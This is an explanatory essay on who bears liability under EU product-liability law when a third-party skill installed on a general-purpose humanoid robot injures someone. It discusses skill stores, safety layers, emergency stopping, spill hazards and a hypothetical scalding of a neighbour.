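# Who answers for harm when a third-party skill runs on a general-purpose robot

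## Robots that run other people's software

A general-purpose robot is sold to do many tasks, including some that nobody has written software for at the time of sale. A welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner has a fixed job when it leaves the factory, whereas a humanoid can walk, balance, see and move its arms, but depends on software to put those abilities to use. The robot and its operating software together are the platform, and the company that makes both is the platform maker.

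A skill is software or data that an owner adds to the platform so that the robot can perform a new task. It may be a recording of joint movements for a dance, a model trained on many examples of picking up a cup, or an ordinary program that combines actions the robot can already perform. The skill developer is the person or firm, independent of the platform maker, that creates the skill. Owners find and install skills through a store run by the platform maker or another company.

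Owners can also install software from outside the platform maker's own store, which phone users know as sideloading. Hugging Face's documentation page *Unitree G1* shows how this works on a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The owner installs a development kit published by Unitree, then adds LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robotics software, and can then train the robot to walk and handle objects in new ways.

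Not every robot on sale can run other people's software, and the platform maker decides in the first place which ones can. According to the stock-market prospectus of Unitree (宇树科技), *招股说明书* (2026), buyers of the "EDU" versions of its G1, R1 and H2 humanoids can add models, programs and hardware, while the basic versions only carry out standard commands such as walking, running and dancing. Price does not determine which robots are open. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) gives the R1's starting price as 29,900 yuan after a cut in June, but every model in a two-armed R1 series that starts at 26,900 yuan accepts outside development, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*.

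### The stores and what is in them

Unitree shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other company, and that December it opened a store for them as a public beta. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot* (Liao, 2025) describes the store's four parts: a meeting place for users, a library of actions, a collection of datasets and a centre for developers. The owner connects the robot to a phone app and sends it an action from the cloud with one click, without any programming. Owners can also upload dances and martial-arts routines they have trained themselves for others to download. The library opened with three actions, Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee.

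Less than a week later, eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* (2025) reported a far larger number, 237 applications from more than 1,200 developers. It put 38% of them in logistics and warehousing, 29% in industrial manufacturing and 17% in service robots, but also described most of the apps as entertainment. These statements contradict each other, because the shares leave only 16% for everything else. The count of 237 is also hard to reconcile with Liao's three actions, so it is safer not to rely on it. When the store opened fully in May 2026 under the name UniStore, CnTechPost still listed dancing, boxing and striding as examples of what Unitree had made available, all for one model, the G1.

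AgiBot, another Chinese maker, had released LinkCraft two months before Unitree's beta. LinkCraft is mainly a free tool that lets people who cannot program create performances for humanoids, rather than a store. EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* gives the tool's purpose as turning humanoids into creative, shareable and entertaining consumer products. That description fits most of what owners could download at the end of 2025.

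Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open-source AI models, runs the store with the most credible claim to a large catalogue. It serves a much smaller machine, Reachy Mini, a desktop robot without arms that the company sells for $299 to $449. The store had around 200 apps when it formally opened in May 2026, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store*, and about 10,000 of the robots were with customers or on their way. Anyone can add an app. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, built an office receptionist in less than two hours, and other apps help with cooking, watch over a baby, or alert people at their desks when their attention wanders. Having no arms rules out accidents such as spilling tea on someone, but an app that parents use as a baby monitor can still do harm if it fails without alerting them.

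In all of these cases the company that makes the robot also runs the store or the tool. OpenMind, an American software company, runs a store for robots that other companies make. The store opened in early 2026 and supports robots from ten manufacturers. Robotics and Automation News names Ubtech, AgiBot, Fourier and LimX among the partners. The apps run on OM1, an operating system that OpenMind also writes. OpenMind's own team built all five apps available at launch, which were for autonomous movement, social behaviour and privacy. The founder, Jan Liphardt, expects thousands, with skills "from nursing and math education to cleaning and home safety".

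On 30 November 2026 LimX Dynamics, a humanoid maker, opened its Skill Store at an event in Shenzhen. The company's founder, Zhang Wei, asked Oli, a full-size humanoid, to hand over the water on the table, and it could not. According to 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), Zhang then added a grasping skill through the store, and the robot picked up the water and handed it over. Nobody controlled it remotely, according to 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026). Oli adjusted its own posture as it took hold. Developers can list a skill once it has passed verification, and an operator can then send it to many robots at once.

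LimX also released tools for making skills, some of which require no code. Before the event, a volunteer spontaneously filmed a dance lasting about ten seconds. The software extracted the movements and trained on them in five to seven minutes, and a second robot danced along. Zhang told 智东西 that such training used to take about two weeks. The demonstration shows that an owner with a phone can now become a skill developer with little effort. However, a dance is much easier to copy than a task that involves objects and people, and the demonstration does not show that anyone can produce a safe household skill in an afternoon.

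EngineAI, also of Shenzhen, is funding more practical skills. It announced in November 2026 that it and several industry funds would put at least 1 billion yuan into partners who develop commercial applications for robots. Tao (2026) reports in *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan for industry* that one partner already uses EngineAI's machines to direct traffic and to help children get to school safely. A faulty skill in either job could hurt people who did not choose to be near a robot.

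Still, a household humanoid that reliably does chores with downloaded skills is not yet an ordinary product. Two days after the LimX launch, Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) quoted the view of Zhang, who is himself selling the idea, that no humanoid on show today will be used "in future scaled applications". The article says most deployments are for demonstrations, greeting guests and simple transport, and that the robots often need a person standing by with a remote control. A staged demonstration with a glass of water is weak evidence that a robot can work in a kitchen. But stores, tools and funding for outside developers are in place before the household robots are, which leaves some time to work out who pays when a skill goes wrong. *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers* (Liu, 2026) reports Liphardt's view, given in June, that progress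 will depend increasingly on safety standards, insurance and regulation rather than on hardware alone.

The press reports of these launches mention no injury from a downloaded skill, but launch reports are a poor place to look for one. The robots can hurt people. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and the larger H2 about 70. On the G1's product page, Unitree warns that the robot is extremely powerful and that users should keep a sufficient safe distance between it and people, which is difficult when the robot is handing someone a drink. Unitree also asks users not to make dangerous modifications.

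### The people involved and what they may owe

When a skill injures someone, up to five parties are involved: the platform maker, the skill developer, the store, the owner and the injured person, who is often a bystander. One party can fill several of these roles. Unitree makes the G1, runs the store for it and supplied actions of its own. OpenMind runs a store and writes an operating system, but other companies build the robots, so the platform maker may be two firms. An owner who uploads a home-made dance becomes a skill developer for everyone who downloads it.

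The law can impose two different obligations on these parties, safety duties and liability. A safety duty is something a party must do before any accident, such as assessing a machine's risks or writing instructions for its safe use. Public authorities enforce these duties and can fine a firm or order it to change or withdraw a product, even if the product has never hurt anyone. Liability is the obligation to compensate a person who has suffered harm. It arises after the accident, and the injured person normally has to claim compensation from an insurer or in court.

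Safety duties and liability for harm overlap less than one might expect. A firm that skips a risk assessment may be fined, but it owes no compensation if nobody is harmed. Performing every safety duty does not rule out liability, and a firm can still owe a great deal if its product turns out to be defective and injures someone. Fines go to the state, not to the injured person. Evidence that a firm neglected a safety duty can help an injured person win a claim, but the claim has its own conditions.

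Those conditions depend on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the other party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a claim against a skill developer, that could mean proving that the developer tested the skill only with an empty cup, when a careful developer would have tested it with a full one. The evidence is in the developer's files and the robot's logs, which an outsider cannot easily obtain. If the developer took all reasonable care, the claim fails even though the skill malfunctioned.

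Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Supporters argue that the maker knows the product best, can reduce the danger at the lowest cost, and can spread the cost of accidents over the price of every unit sold. The argument is stronger for a company that sells thousands of robots than for a hobbyist who gives a skill away and has no sales over which to spread the cost.

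Under strict liability, a maker is liable for an accident only if a defect in the product caused the harm. A robot can spill tea without being defective. If a guest knocks its arm, for example, the robot may have behaved as well as anyone was entitled to expect. Strict liability applies to those who make products or help bring them to market, which normally excludes an owner who merely uses a robot at home. A claim against the owner will usually rest on negligence, such as ignoring a warning.

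### A scalded neighbour

Suppose someone in an EU country buys a new household humanoid. The EU's new product liability directive covers the robot because it went on the market after 9 December 2026. The owner downloads a skill called "carry hot drinks", written by a two-person firm, from the platform maker's own store. When a neighbour visits, the owner asks the robot for tea, and it carries in a full mug from the kitchen. The mug tips as the robot holds it out, and the tea scalds the neighbour. Medical treatment, lost earnings and pain come to 60,000 euros.

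Nobody knows yet why the mug tipped. The skill may have moved the arm too fast for a full mug. The platform's safety layer, which sets its own limits on speed, force, position and stopping, perhaps should have slowed the arm so close to a person. The robot's camera system may have given the wrong position for the neighbour's hand. Whoever checked the skill for the store may have missed a fault that a simple test would have found. Or the owner may have dismissed a notice to use only cups with lids. Several of these may be true.

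Small changes to the facts could also matter. The owner might have sideloaded the skill instead of getting it from the store, its author might be a hobbyist who published it for free, or the two-person firm might have updated it the night before.

The neighbour bought nothing, accepted no terms of use and has no contract with any of the companies. There are three possible defendants, because the platform maker also runs the store. The skill developer wrote the instructions for the task that went wrong, but it is a two-person firm that may have neither 60,000 euros nor insurance, so a judgment against it may be worth little. The platform maker may be a company on the scale of Unitree, which had revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 according to 宇树科技. It can pay, but it did not write the skill. The owner chose the skill and asked for the tea, but could see no more of the code than the neighbour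 could.

Which of them must pay the neighbour, and if more than one must, how much of the 60,000 euros does each end up paying?

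## What a skill can make the robot do, and what the platform can prevent

To determine whose mistake scalded the neighbour, we need to know whose software was moving the arm, and it usually comes from more than one company. The "Carry hot drinks" skill may have set the speed of the hand, while the platform turned that speed into joint movements, kept the robot upright and checked the commands against its own limits. How much the skill controls varies, because some skills only specify the task and others specify how each joint moves.

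### From a request to the motors

A request for tea passes through several levels of software before a motor turns. Software at the top level, now often a language model, takes the task instruction and breaks it into steps such as finding the mug, gripping it, walking to the sofa and handing it over. A program or a policy then works out the movements for each step. In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into the next action, and a learned policy is a neural network trained on examples.

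The policy produces a stream of motion commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses policies that take a camera image and a written instruction and return a speed and a rotation for the robot's hand, plus a command for the gripper. In the paper's simulations, the robot received a new command twenty times a second. Between the policy and the motors, joint control converts each command into targets for the individual joints. On a humanoid, it also moves the legs and waist so that the robot does not topple.

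An instruction loses information as it is translated into motion commands and then into joint angles. "Hand over the tea" includes the object being carried, but "move the hand forward at half a metre per second" does not, and a target angle for the elbow no longer refers to the hand. A safety layer that works on motion commands and joints therefore has no information about what the robot is carrying, or why, unless somebody supplies it.

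Skills enter this stack at different levels. A recorded motion file, such as a downloaded dance, is a list of timed joint positions and enters near the bottom. It has no instructions for reacting to the surroundings, so unless the platform intervenes, the robot will perform the same kick whether the room is empty or a toddler is standing in front of it. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* notes that such a file is closely tied to balance and physical contact, so checking it matters more than checking an ordinary consumer app.

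Programs in the style of ROS, the open-source Robot Operating System, consist of small processes called nodes, which exchange messages through named channels called topics. One node might publish the position of a mug, and another might read it and publish a speed for the arm. Such a program can connect to the robot's control system at almost any level where the platform has a topic that accepts its messages.

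A trained policy replaces the middle of the stack. Its developer can't tell what it will do with a full mug by reading through it, so they have to test it. Checking only whether the mug arrives is a poor test. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scored policies on safety constraints as well as on finishing the task. The openly available policy OpenVLA-7B broke at least one constraint in at least 12.5% of its runs in one set of simulated tasks and at least 13% in another. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also found a clear gap between completing tasks and complying strictly with safety rules, which more varied training data narrowed but did not close. This benchmark also runs only in simulation, where people do not behave unpredictably, so its results may make the policies look safer than they are.

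The fourth kind of skill, an app that prompts a language model, enters at the top and may contain nothing but text. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for household tasks, includes such a prompt, which tells the robot to keep a stable grasp, make sure liquids end up in the intended container, and slow down or stop if it cannot finish the task safely. If "carry hot drinks" works this way, the two-person firm wrote only a page of advice, and somebody else's software controlled all the movement. It would be hard to blame the firm for a jerk of the elbow that it had no means of commanding, though it did decide to offer a skill for hot drinks without that control.

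The platform maker decides how much low-level control outside developers get. Rainbow Robotics' *Level 1 Developer Guide (High-Level Commands · LV1 SDK)* separates high-level access, for predefined actions and gaits, from direct access to sensors and motors. Even high-level access includes learned and custom gaits, and the guide warns that these can lead to falls and collisions and tells developers to try new behaviour in simulation first. On the G1, according to Unitree's *High-level motion service interface*, a program can command the arm motors while the robot's built-in controller handles walking. In debugging mode, the built-in controller shuts down completely, so a skill must also balance the robot and runs without whatever protection that controller gave.

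### Limits and permissions

The simplest part of a safety layer is a set of fixed limits. If a skill commands a hand speed of 2 metres per second and the limit is 1, the hand moves at 1. Limits on force and on the space the arm may enter work similarly.

Better filters adjust the limit to the situation. Many of them use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. A simple example is the distance between the hand and an obstacle. The smaller the number gets, the more slowly the filter allows it to shrink. If the speed limit per second is twice the remaining distance, the hand may approach someone's face at 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. The filter passes commands that stay within the limit unchanged and replaces any other command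 with the nearest one that does.

Hu and colleagues put a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, behind an existing learned policy without retraining the policy. A platform maker would have to do the same with a skill it did not write. In 32 simulated scenarios, each run 50 times, AEGIS improved the rate of avoiding obstacles by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10% compared with unfiltered policies.

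Hu and colleagues also prove mathematically that the robot's hand cannot hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the cameras have captured the obstacle's position and whole shape correctly. It doesn't cover the robot's elbow, and it covers only the one obstacle that a vision model has picked as the most critical. If the camera system misjudged where the neighbour's hand was, the guarantee would not apply. Handovers are also difficult because the robot has to bring the mug right up to a person. A filter that treats the neighbour's hand as an obstacle makes this impossible, and one that exempts the hand gives no protection at the moment when the tea spilled.

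A safety layer also needs permissions, because a limit is of little use if the skill can turn it off. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces*, which documents the company's Daystar robot, lists the functions that a program may call, including the software emergency stop, resuming after an emergency stop, and a switch for obstacle avoidance. A careful developer may have good reasons to use all of these, such as turning off obstacle avoidance so the robot can fit through a narrow door. But a careless developer's skill could restart a robot that somebody had just stopped. Just as phone makers decide which apps may use the microphone, a robot maker could reserve the restart for a person pressing a button.

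### Why a force limit misses the tea

A full mug weighs about 0.4 kilograms. When the robot moves it at 0.5 metres per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 0.4 × 0.5², or 0.05 joules, which is what it would gain by falling 1.3 centimetres. Including 2 kilograms of moving arm brings the total to only 0.3 joules. A limit strict enough to forbid a bump with this little energy would leave the robot hardly able to touch anyone.

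If the mug holds 0.2 kilograms of tea at 80 degrees, the tea gives off about 38,000 joules of heat as it cools to skin temperature, roughly 750,000 times the energy of the movement. Most of this heat will go into clothes, the sofa and the air, but a small part of it is enough to burn someone.

Contact limits do not cover this, because they are meant to prevent crushing and bruising. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* describes the research behind one set of limits from 2016. The University of Mainz tested 100 people on 29 regions of the body to find out where contact begins to hurt. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, expresses such limits as force and pressure. A newer draft standard that also covers household robots uses energy, energy per unit of area and dynamic force, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO 21260*.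 None of these quantities measures temperature or sharpness. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked in 2016 whether a robot with limited force is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

Researchers now distinguish physical safety, which depends on positions, speeds and forces, from semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of semantic hazards, including a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry in the hand of a one-year-old, and describes a complete list of rules against such hazards as infeasible. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) discusses a robot arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop, a case very close to the tea. The arm touches nothing along its path, so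 a planner that only avoids collisions accepts it. The paper's proposed planner accounts for what the robot is holding and what is nearby, and in simulated homes it chose paths with less exposure to this kind of risk.

A filter can also learn to recognise hazards, such as spilling, that are hard to write down as a formula but easy to see in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained one to keep a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. A platform maker could in principle offer protection against spills, but it would first have to identify spilling as a hazard, which the developer of a skill called "carry hot drinks" would almost certainly do.

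### Stopping without falling or spilling

On most machines the last resort is to cut the power. A factory arm then stops harmlessly, but a walking humanoid is safe only while its balancing software works. Without power it falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

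To locate the gap, the researchers, who work at Siemens, set up a G1 in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres and surrounded it with certified safety equipment, including a light curtain that sends a stop command when someone reaches through it. Engineers have established methods for calculating how often such equipment fails. In Siemens' reference design for an ordinary machine, the last element is a pair of switches that cut the power, which fails dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. In the G1, the balancing software takes the place of the switches, and nobody has a comparable figure for it. The researchers also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. These results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show much about how rarely a stop would fail.

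The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest, and Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so a stop that takes 1.1 seconds requires a distance of at least 1.76 metres. A factory can provide that distance, but a robot has to be closer than that to hand somebody a mug.

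A controlled stop can also come too late, because a robot in the middle of a fast turn may fall whatever it does. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate continuously whether a humanoid could still stop safely. When the estimate drops too low, the monitor switches control from the task to a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance. The design is sensible, but Sun and colleagues trained the monitor for a known task in a known environment, and the maker of an open platform does not know what tasks its customers will download. The stable stance also has both arms raised beside the body, so a robot holding a full mug could spill it.

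Long, Abbeel and colleagues argue in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) that a platform's stopping system should need training only once, whatever skills come later. Their system receives no information about the skill that was running. They tested it on a simulated G1 from 179,650 starting positions, taken from recordings of human movement not used in its training. It stopped the robot upright in 96.4% of them, and the success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second.

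They then tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. The three easiest had one to three failed stops each. For the second hardest, the paper reports both one failure and a failure rate of 50%, which cannot both be right. The hardest had 28 failed stops. For such cases, a second part of the system predicts whether a stop will succeed and, if it predicts failure, lets the robot go down with its joints damped. In movements similar to its training data, this part wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that were going to fail. The results suggest that a platform maker can make walking and household chores fairly safe to interrupt without knowing the skill, but cannot do the same for every uploaded acrobatic routine. It can refuse to run such a routine, or make the owner clear the room first.

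Long and colleagues count a stop as successful if the robot ends up standing still, even if the tea spills. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, studied how to prevent such spills, using a real robot arm and a container of water 8 centimetres across, about the width of a mug. In one test the arm was moving at roughly 0.49 metres per second when the stop began, almost the speed assumed for the tea. An ordinary quick stop took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. Their method, which predicts how the liquid will slosh and brakes accordingly, took 0.99 seconds and held the tilt to 5 degrees.

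In a container of this width, a tilt of 26.4 degrees raises the water about 2 centimetres up the side, while a tilt of 5 degrees raises it 3.5 millimetres. A mug filled to within a centimetre of the rim would spill at the first tilt but not the second. The emergency stop could therefore have caused the scald by itself. If the safety layer detected the neighbour's knee and braked as hard as it could, it could have thrown the tea over the neighbour while working as designed, even though the skill did nothing wrong in its last second.

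The gentler stop took about 40% longer in this test, although in a second test it was as fast as the ordinary one. It is the better choice when the robot is carrying hot tea, but a worse one when a child's fingers are about to get caught. The robot can choose correctly only if it has information about the load, and Hynninen and Kyrki's method also needs the container's shape and fill level. A skill developer could supply this information if the platform maker has built a way to receive it. The platform maker could instead limit every movement to a speed that is safe for a full mug, but this would also slow tasks such as folding towels.

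### Monitoring a skill from outside

A learned policy can fail in ways that no fixed limit covers, so researchers have also built monitors that track the task and raise an alarm when it goes wrong. Some of them do not need the developer's cooperation while the robot is running. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses only the task instruction and camera images to estimate how far the task has progressed and whether it has failed. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships that matter for a task, such as the one between the gripper and the object it holds, also without using the policy's internal data. But it learns from successful demonstrations of the task, so for a third-party skill the platform maker would have to get these from the developer or record its own.

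An alarm also has to come early. If the mug is 30 centimetres above the neighbour's lap when it tips, the tea lands a quarter of a second later. The G1 in the Siemens tests needed at least 0.3 seconds to stop, and stopping would not undo the spill. A warning before the hand moves would help. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that judges the present situation with a second network that predicts how risky the result of the policy's proposed action will be. The paper reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning, both in simulation and on real robots. The detector learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The two-person firm probably has recordings of spilled tea from its own tests, but the platform maker probably does not.

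The speed of the checks is another constraint. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts geometric filters, which are fast enough to check every command, with monitors that interpret the meaning of a scene roughly once a second. At half a metre per second, the mug travels about 50 centimetres between the slower checks, and that may be the full distance of the handover. The survey also describes lighter methods intended to combine the two approaches.

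After the alarm, the platform needs a safe action for the robot to fall back on. No single fallback suits every situation, since standing still is safe in a living room but not in a closing doorway. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several fallbacks at once and, in milliseconds, picks one that stays within the safety limits. It worked on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a small drone. Its simulations use 4 to 12 numbers to describe a machine, whereas the stopping system that Long and colleagues built for the G1 takes in 93, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a humanoid.

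Sinha and colleagues conclude that the guardrails of a general-purpose robot may have to be as general as the robot. Nobody sells such a guardrail yet. Today, a platform maker can reliably enforce limits on speed and space, can usually stop a slow-moving robot without it falling over, and can detect some failures of some tasks. It can't reasonably be expected to catch every bad skill, because the published methods can't do that, but it also can't credibly claim that it could do nothing about other people's skills.

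### Two harmless skills at once

Suppose the owner has also installed "greet guests", a free skill that lifts the robot's right hand and waves whenever the camera recognises a new face. Both this skill and "carry hot drinks" work perfectly when run alone. But when the robot comes in with the mug in its right hand and the neighbour looks up, both skills send commands to the same arm.

When two skills send conflicting commands, neither developer could have found the fault by testing one skill alone, and the developers may not have heard of each other. The wiki Robotics Knowledgebase warns that the G1, a current robot, can receive high-level and joint-level commands at the same time and may try to carry out both. It recommends a gate that lets through commands from only one source.

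In *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021), Xu, Zhang and Bao studied such conflicts before robots had stores like today's. They collected 941 code repositories from the ROS platform, with about 3,100 packages, and sorted them into 17 types of function, such as mapping, path planning and speech. They then graphed which functions can affect others, either directly through messages or indirectly, when one function moves the robot and so changes what another senses. They checked the graph against 110 apps for 24 robots.

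They used the graph to identify three kinds of risk. In the first, several nodes write to the same channel, as the two skills do with the arm. The second is a mismatch between how fast the robot moves and how many images per second it can process. The third is breaking a rule of the place or the task, such as running a robot vacuum cleaner while somebody is asleep. In four larger apps, one for the home and three for driving, their tool found 198 risky interactions. These are places where something could go wrong, not accidents, and the software is now several generations old.

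Xu and colleagues were mainly worried about malicious code, and they showed that an attack was practical. They uploaded two packages with hidden attacks to the ROS platform, installed them on a small wheeled robot, and made it crash in a corridor by sending "turn right" on the channel that the navigation software was using. Non-malicious code can cause the same conflict between commands. To resolve such conflicts, they inserted coordination nodes, which receive the competing commands and let through the one with the highest priority. Ten of these nodes delayed a command by about 5 milliseconds, so the delay is a poor reason to leave them out.

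A gate on the arm would have protected the neighbour from "greet guests", but it would not help with the second kind of risk, in which the skills never command the same thing. Imagine a battery-saving skill that cuts the camera from 30 images per second to 2. A mug carried at half a metre per second then moves 25 centimetres between images instead of 1.7, and "carry hot drinks" still aims for where the neighbour's hand was up to half a second ago. Only the platform maker can prevent this, by refusing to lower the camera rate while another skill depends on it, or by slowing the arm to match.

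### Who could have prevented which accident

Most arguments about fault begin with who could have prevented the accident, although being able to prevent it is not the same as being liable for it. The answers in this section assume a platform with a working safety layer and the methods available at the end of 2026.

| What goes wrong | What would have prevented it | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
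| The skill swings a full mug too hard, but within the platform's speed limit | Gentler movements and tests with a full mug | Developer |
| The skill releases the mug before the neighbour has a firm hold | A check of the grip before letting go | Developer |
| The skill asks for a dangerous speed close to a person, and the arm obeys | A lower speed in the skill, or a working limit in the safety layer | Both |
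| The platform's camera system reports the wrong position for the neighbour's hand | More accurate sensing, or slower movement when the position is uncertain | Platform maker |
| An emergency stop throws the tea out of the mug | A skill that reports its load and a platform that can brake more gently | Both, but only together |
| A recorded dance continues while a child walks into its path | A platform that stops the motion when somebody comes close | Platform maker |
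| An acrobatic routine brings the robot into a state from which it can only fall | A milder routine, or a platform that refuses to run it near people | Both |
| A skill switches off obstacle avoidance and the robot hits someone | A skill that leaves it on, or a platform that withholds the permission | Both |
| Two sound skills command the same arm | A gate that gives the arm to one skill at a time | Platform maker |
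| One skill slows the camera that another skill relies on | A check for conflicts between running skills | Platform maker |
| A guest knocks the arm during the handover, too late for any reaction | Nothing in the software, though a lid on the mug would have helped | Neither |
| A learned policy fails in a situation that reasonable tests did not cover, and no monitor gives a warning in time | No method that is reliable today | Neither |

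## Is a skill a product?

Strict liability covers only products and their components. If the "carry hot drinks" skill is neither, the neighbour's claim against the two-person firm that wrote it has to rest on negligence. The robot is clearly a product, but a skill may not be, because it can be a program, a list of joint positions or a page of text.

### Software and information

The European Union's new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, defines a product as any movable thing, even if it is built into or connected to something else. The definition expressly includes electricity, raw materials, software and "digital manufacturing files". Lawyers used to disagree over whether software was a product, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, but the new definition settles the question.

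The directive does not define software, but its recitals give examples. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems, and treats them alike whether they are stored on a device or run in the cloud. An ordinary program that reads the robot's camera and moves its arm is therefore a product.

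The same recital excludes information, so product liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper Krone. The paper's health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

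Information like this does harm only when a person reads and acts on it, whereas software can cause damage "through its execution", according to recital 13. A program that makes a robot carry full mugs at one metre per second is software, while a web page that recommends that speed is information.

Source code is harder to classify, because many robot programs are written in Python, which computers run directly from the programmer's text, so the file the owner installs is the source code. If the exclusion covered every such file, liability would depend on the choice of programming language. The word "mere" suggests a narrower reading, in which the exclusion covers code that someone publishes for others to read or build on, but not code that a developer supplies for a robot to run.

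### A dance is not a manufacturing file

A digital manufacturing file is a digital version of an object, or a template for one, that contains the information a machine needs to make it automatically. The European Union lists drills, lathes, mills and 3D printers as examples of these machines. If a printed chair leg snaps because the design file was wrong, the company that supplied the file can be liable for harm caused by the fall.

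A recorded dance also controls a machine, but it produces no new object, so the file is not a template for anything. A skill that makes the robot carve a wooden spoon could fit the definition if it includes the spoon's design. Because recital 16 excludes "digital files as such", the dance is a product only if it counts as software.

The argument that the dance is not a product starts from that recital. The legislators considered files that control machines and included only those used to make things, which suggests they meant to leave out the rest. A list of joint positions is also data in the ordinary sense, much like the notes in a music file.

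The argument for treating a list of movements as a product is that the robot executes it without anybody reading it or deciding to follow it. A program of a thousand "move joint" commands would be software, and a developer should not escape strict liability by saving the same movements as a table. This is the better argument, because the kick that hits a child is the same in either format. It would also be odd for strict liability to cover a file that makes a lathe cut a bad chair leg but not one that makes a robot kick someone.

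National parliaments can do little to settle the point, because the directive forbids them to diverge from its rules except where it expressly allows this. According to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Hungary's new law and Croatia's draft name software and digital manufacturing files, as the directive does. The Court of Justice will have to decide. Until then, a store can reduce the uncertainty by delivering each dance inside an app that plays it, since the app is clearly software.

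### Weights, prompts and datasets

A learned skill usually comes as a file of weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network. Courts will probably treat weights that a developer supplies for a robot to run as software, or as part of it. Everything specific to carrying tea is in the weights, so the program that runs the network cannot do the task without them. Recital 13 also names AI systems, and a robot policy without its weights is not a working AI system. A developer could still argue that the weights are only data, because they do nothing until a program runs the network, and that program often comes from the platform or a free toolkit such as LeRobot.

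Developers could also claim that whatever a model puts out is information, and rely on the Krone judgment. Bertuzzi (2024) describes this argument for AI companies generally in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, and replies that Krone was a much simpler case, about a newspaper, and concerned a product rather than a component. A simpler reply for robots is that a policy's output goes to the motors, whereas a chatbot's answer harms someone only if a person acts on it.

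Prompts are the kind of skill whose status as a product is most doubtful. A prompt is ordinary text, and the same sentences in a butler's handbook would be information. Source code can fall outside the definition of a product, and instructions in plain English seem even further from it. However, the developer writes the prompt for a language model that turns it into movement, much as a computer turns Python into movement. Whether a prompt counts as a product may depend on how the owner gets it. If the owner installs an app with one click and the prompt is inside it, the app is software, and its behaviour includes whatever the prompt causes. If the owner copies a paragraph from a forum into the robot's settings, the paragraph looks much more like the horseradish advice, because a person read it and chose to use it.

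Suppose someone shares a dataset in Unitree's store, with 500 recordings of a robot handing over empty mugs, and the two-person firm trains "carry hot drinks" on it. The dataset by itself is very unlikely to be a product, even though it may well have caused the accident, because no robot runs it and the directive defines data separately. A lawyer might call the recordings a raw material, which the directive counts as a product, but the recital's examples of raw materials are gas and water. The firm that trained the policy made the product and is responsible for training it only on empty mugs. The neighbour could still sue whoever shared the recordings for negligence, because the directive leaves such claims under national law intact.

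### Why sideloading makes the question matter more

A skill that is not a product can still be a component. The European Union directive defines a component as any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it. The item need not be software, so a list of joint positions qualifies.

The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective and became part of it within the manufacturer's control. This broadly means the platform maker supplied the component or agreed to its inclusion. Without that control, recital 36 supports a claim against the component's maker only if the component is itself a product.

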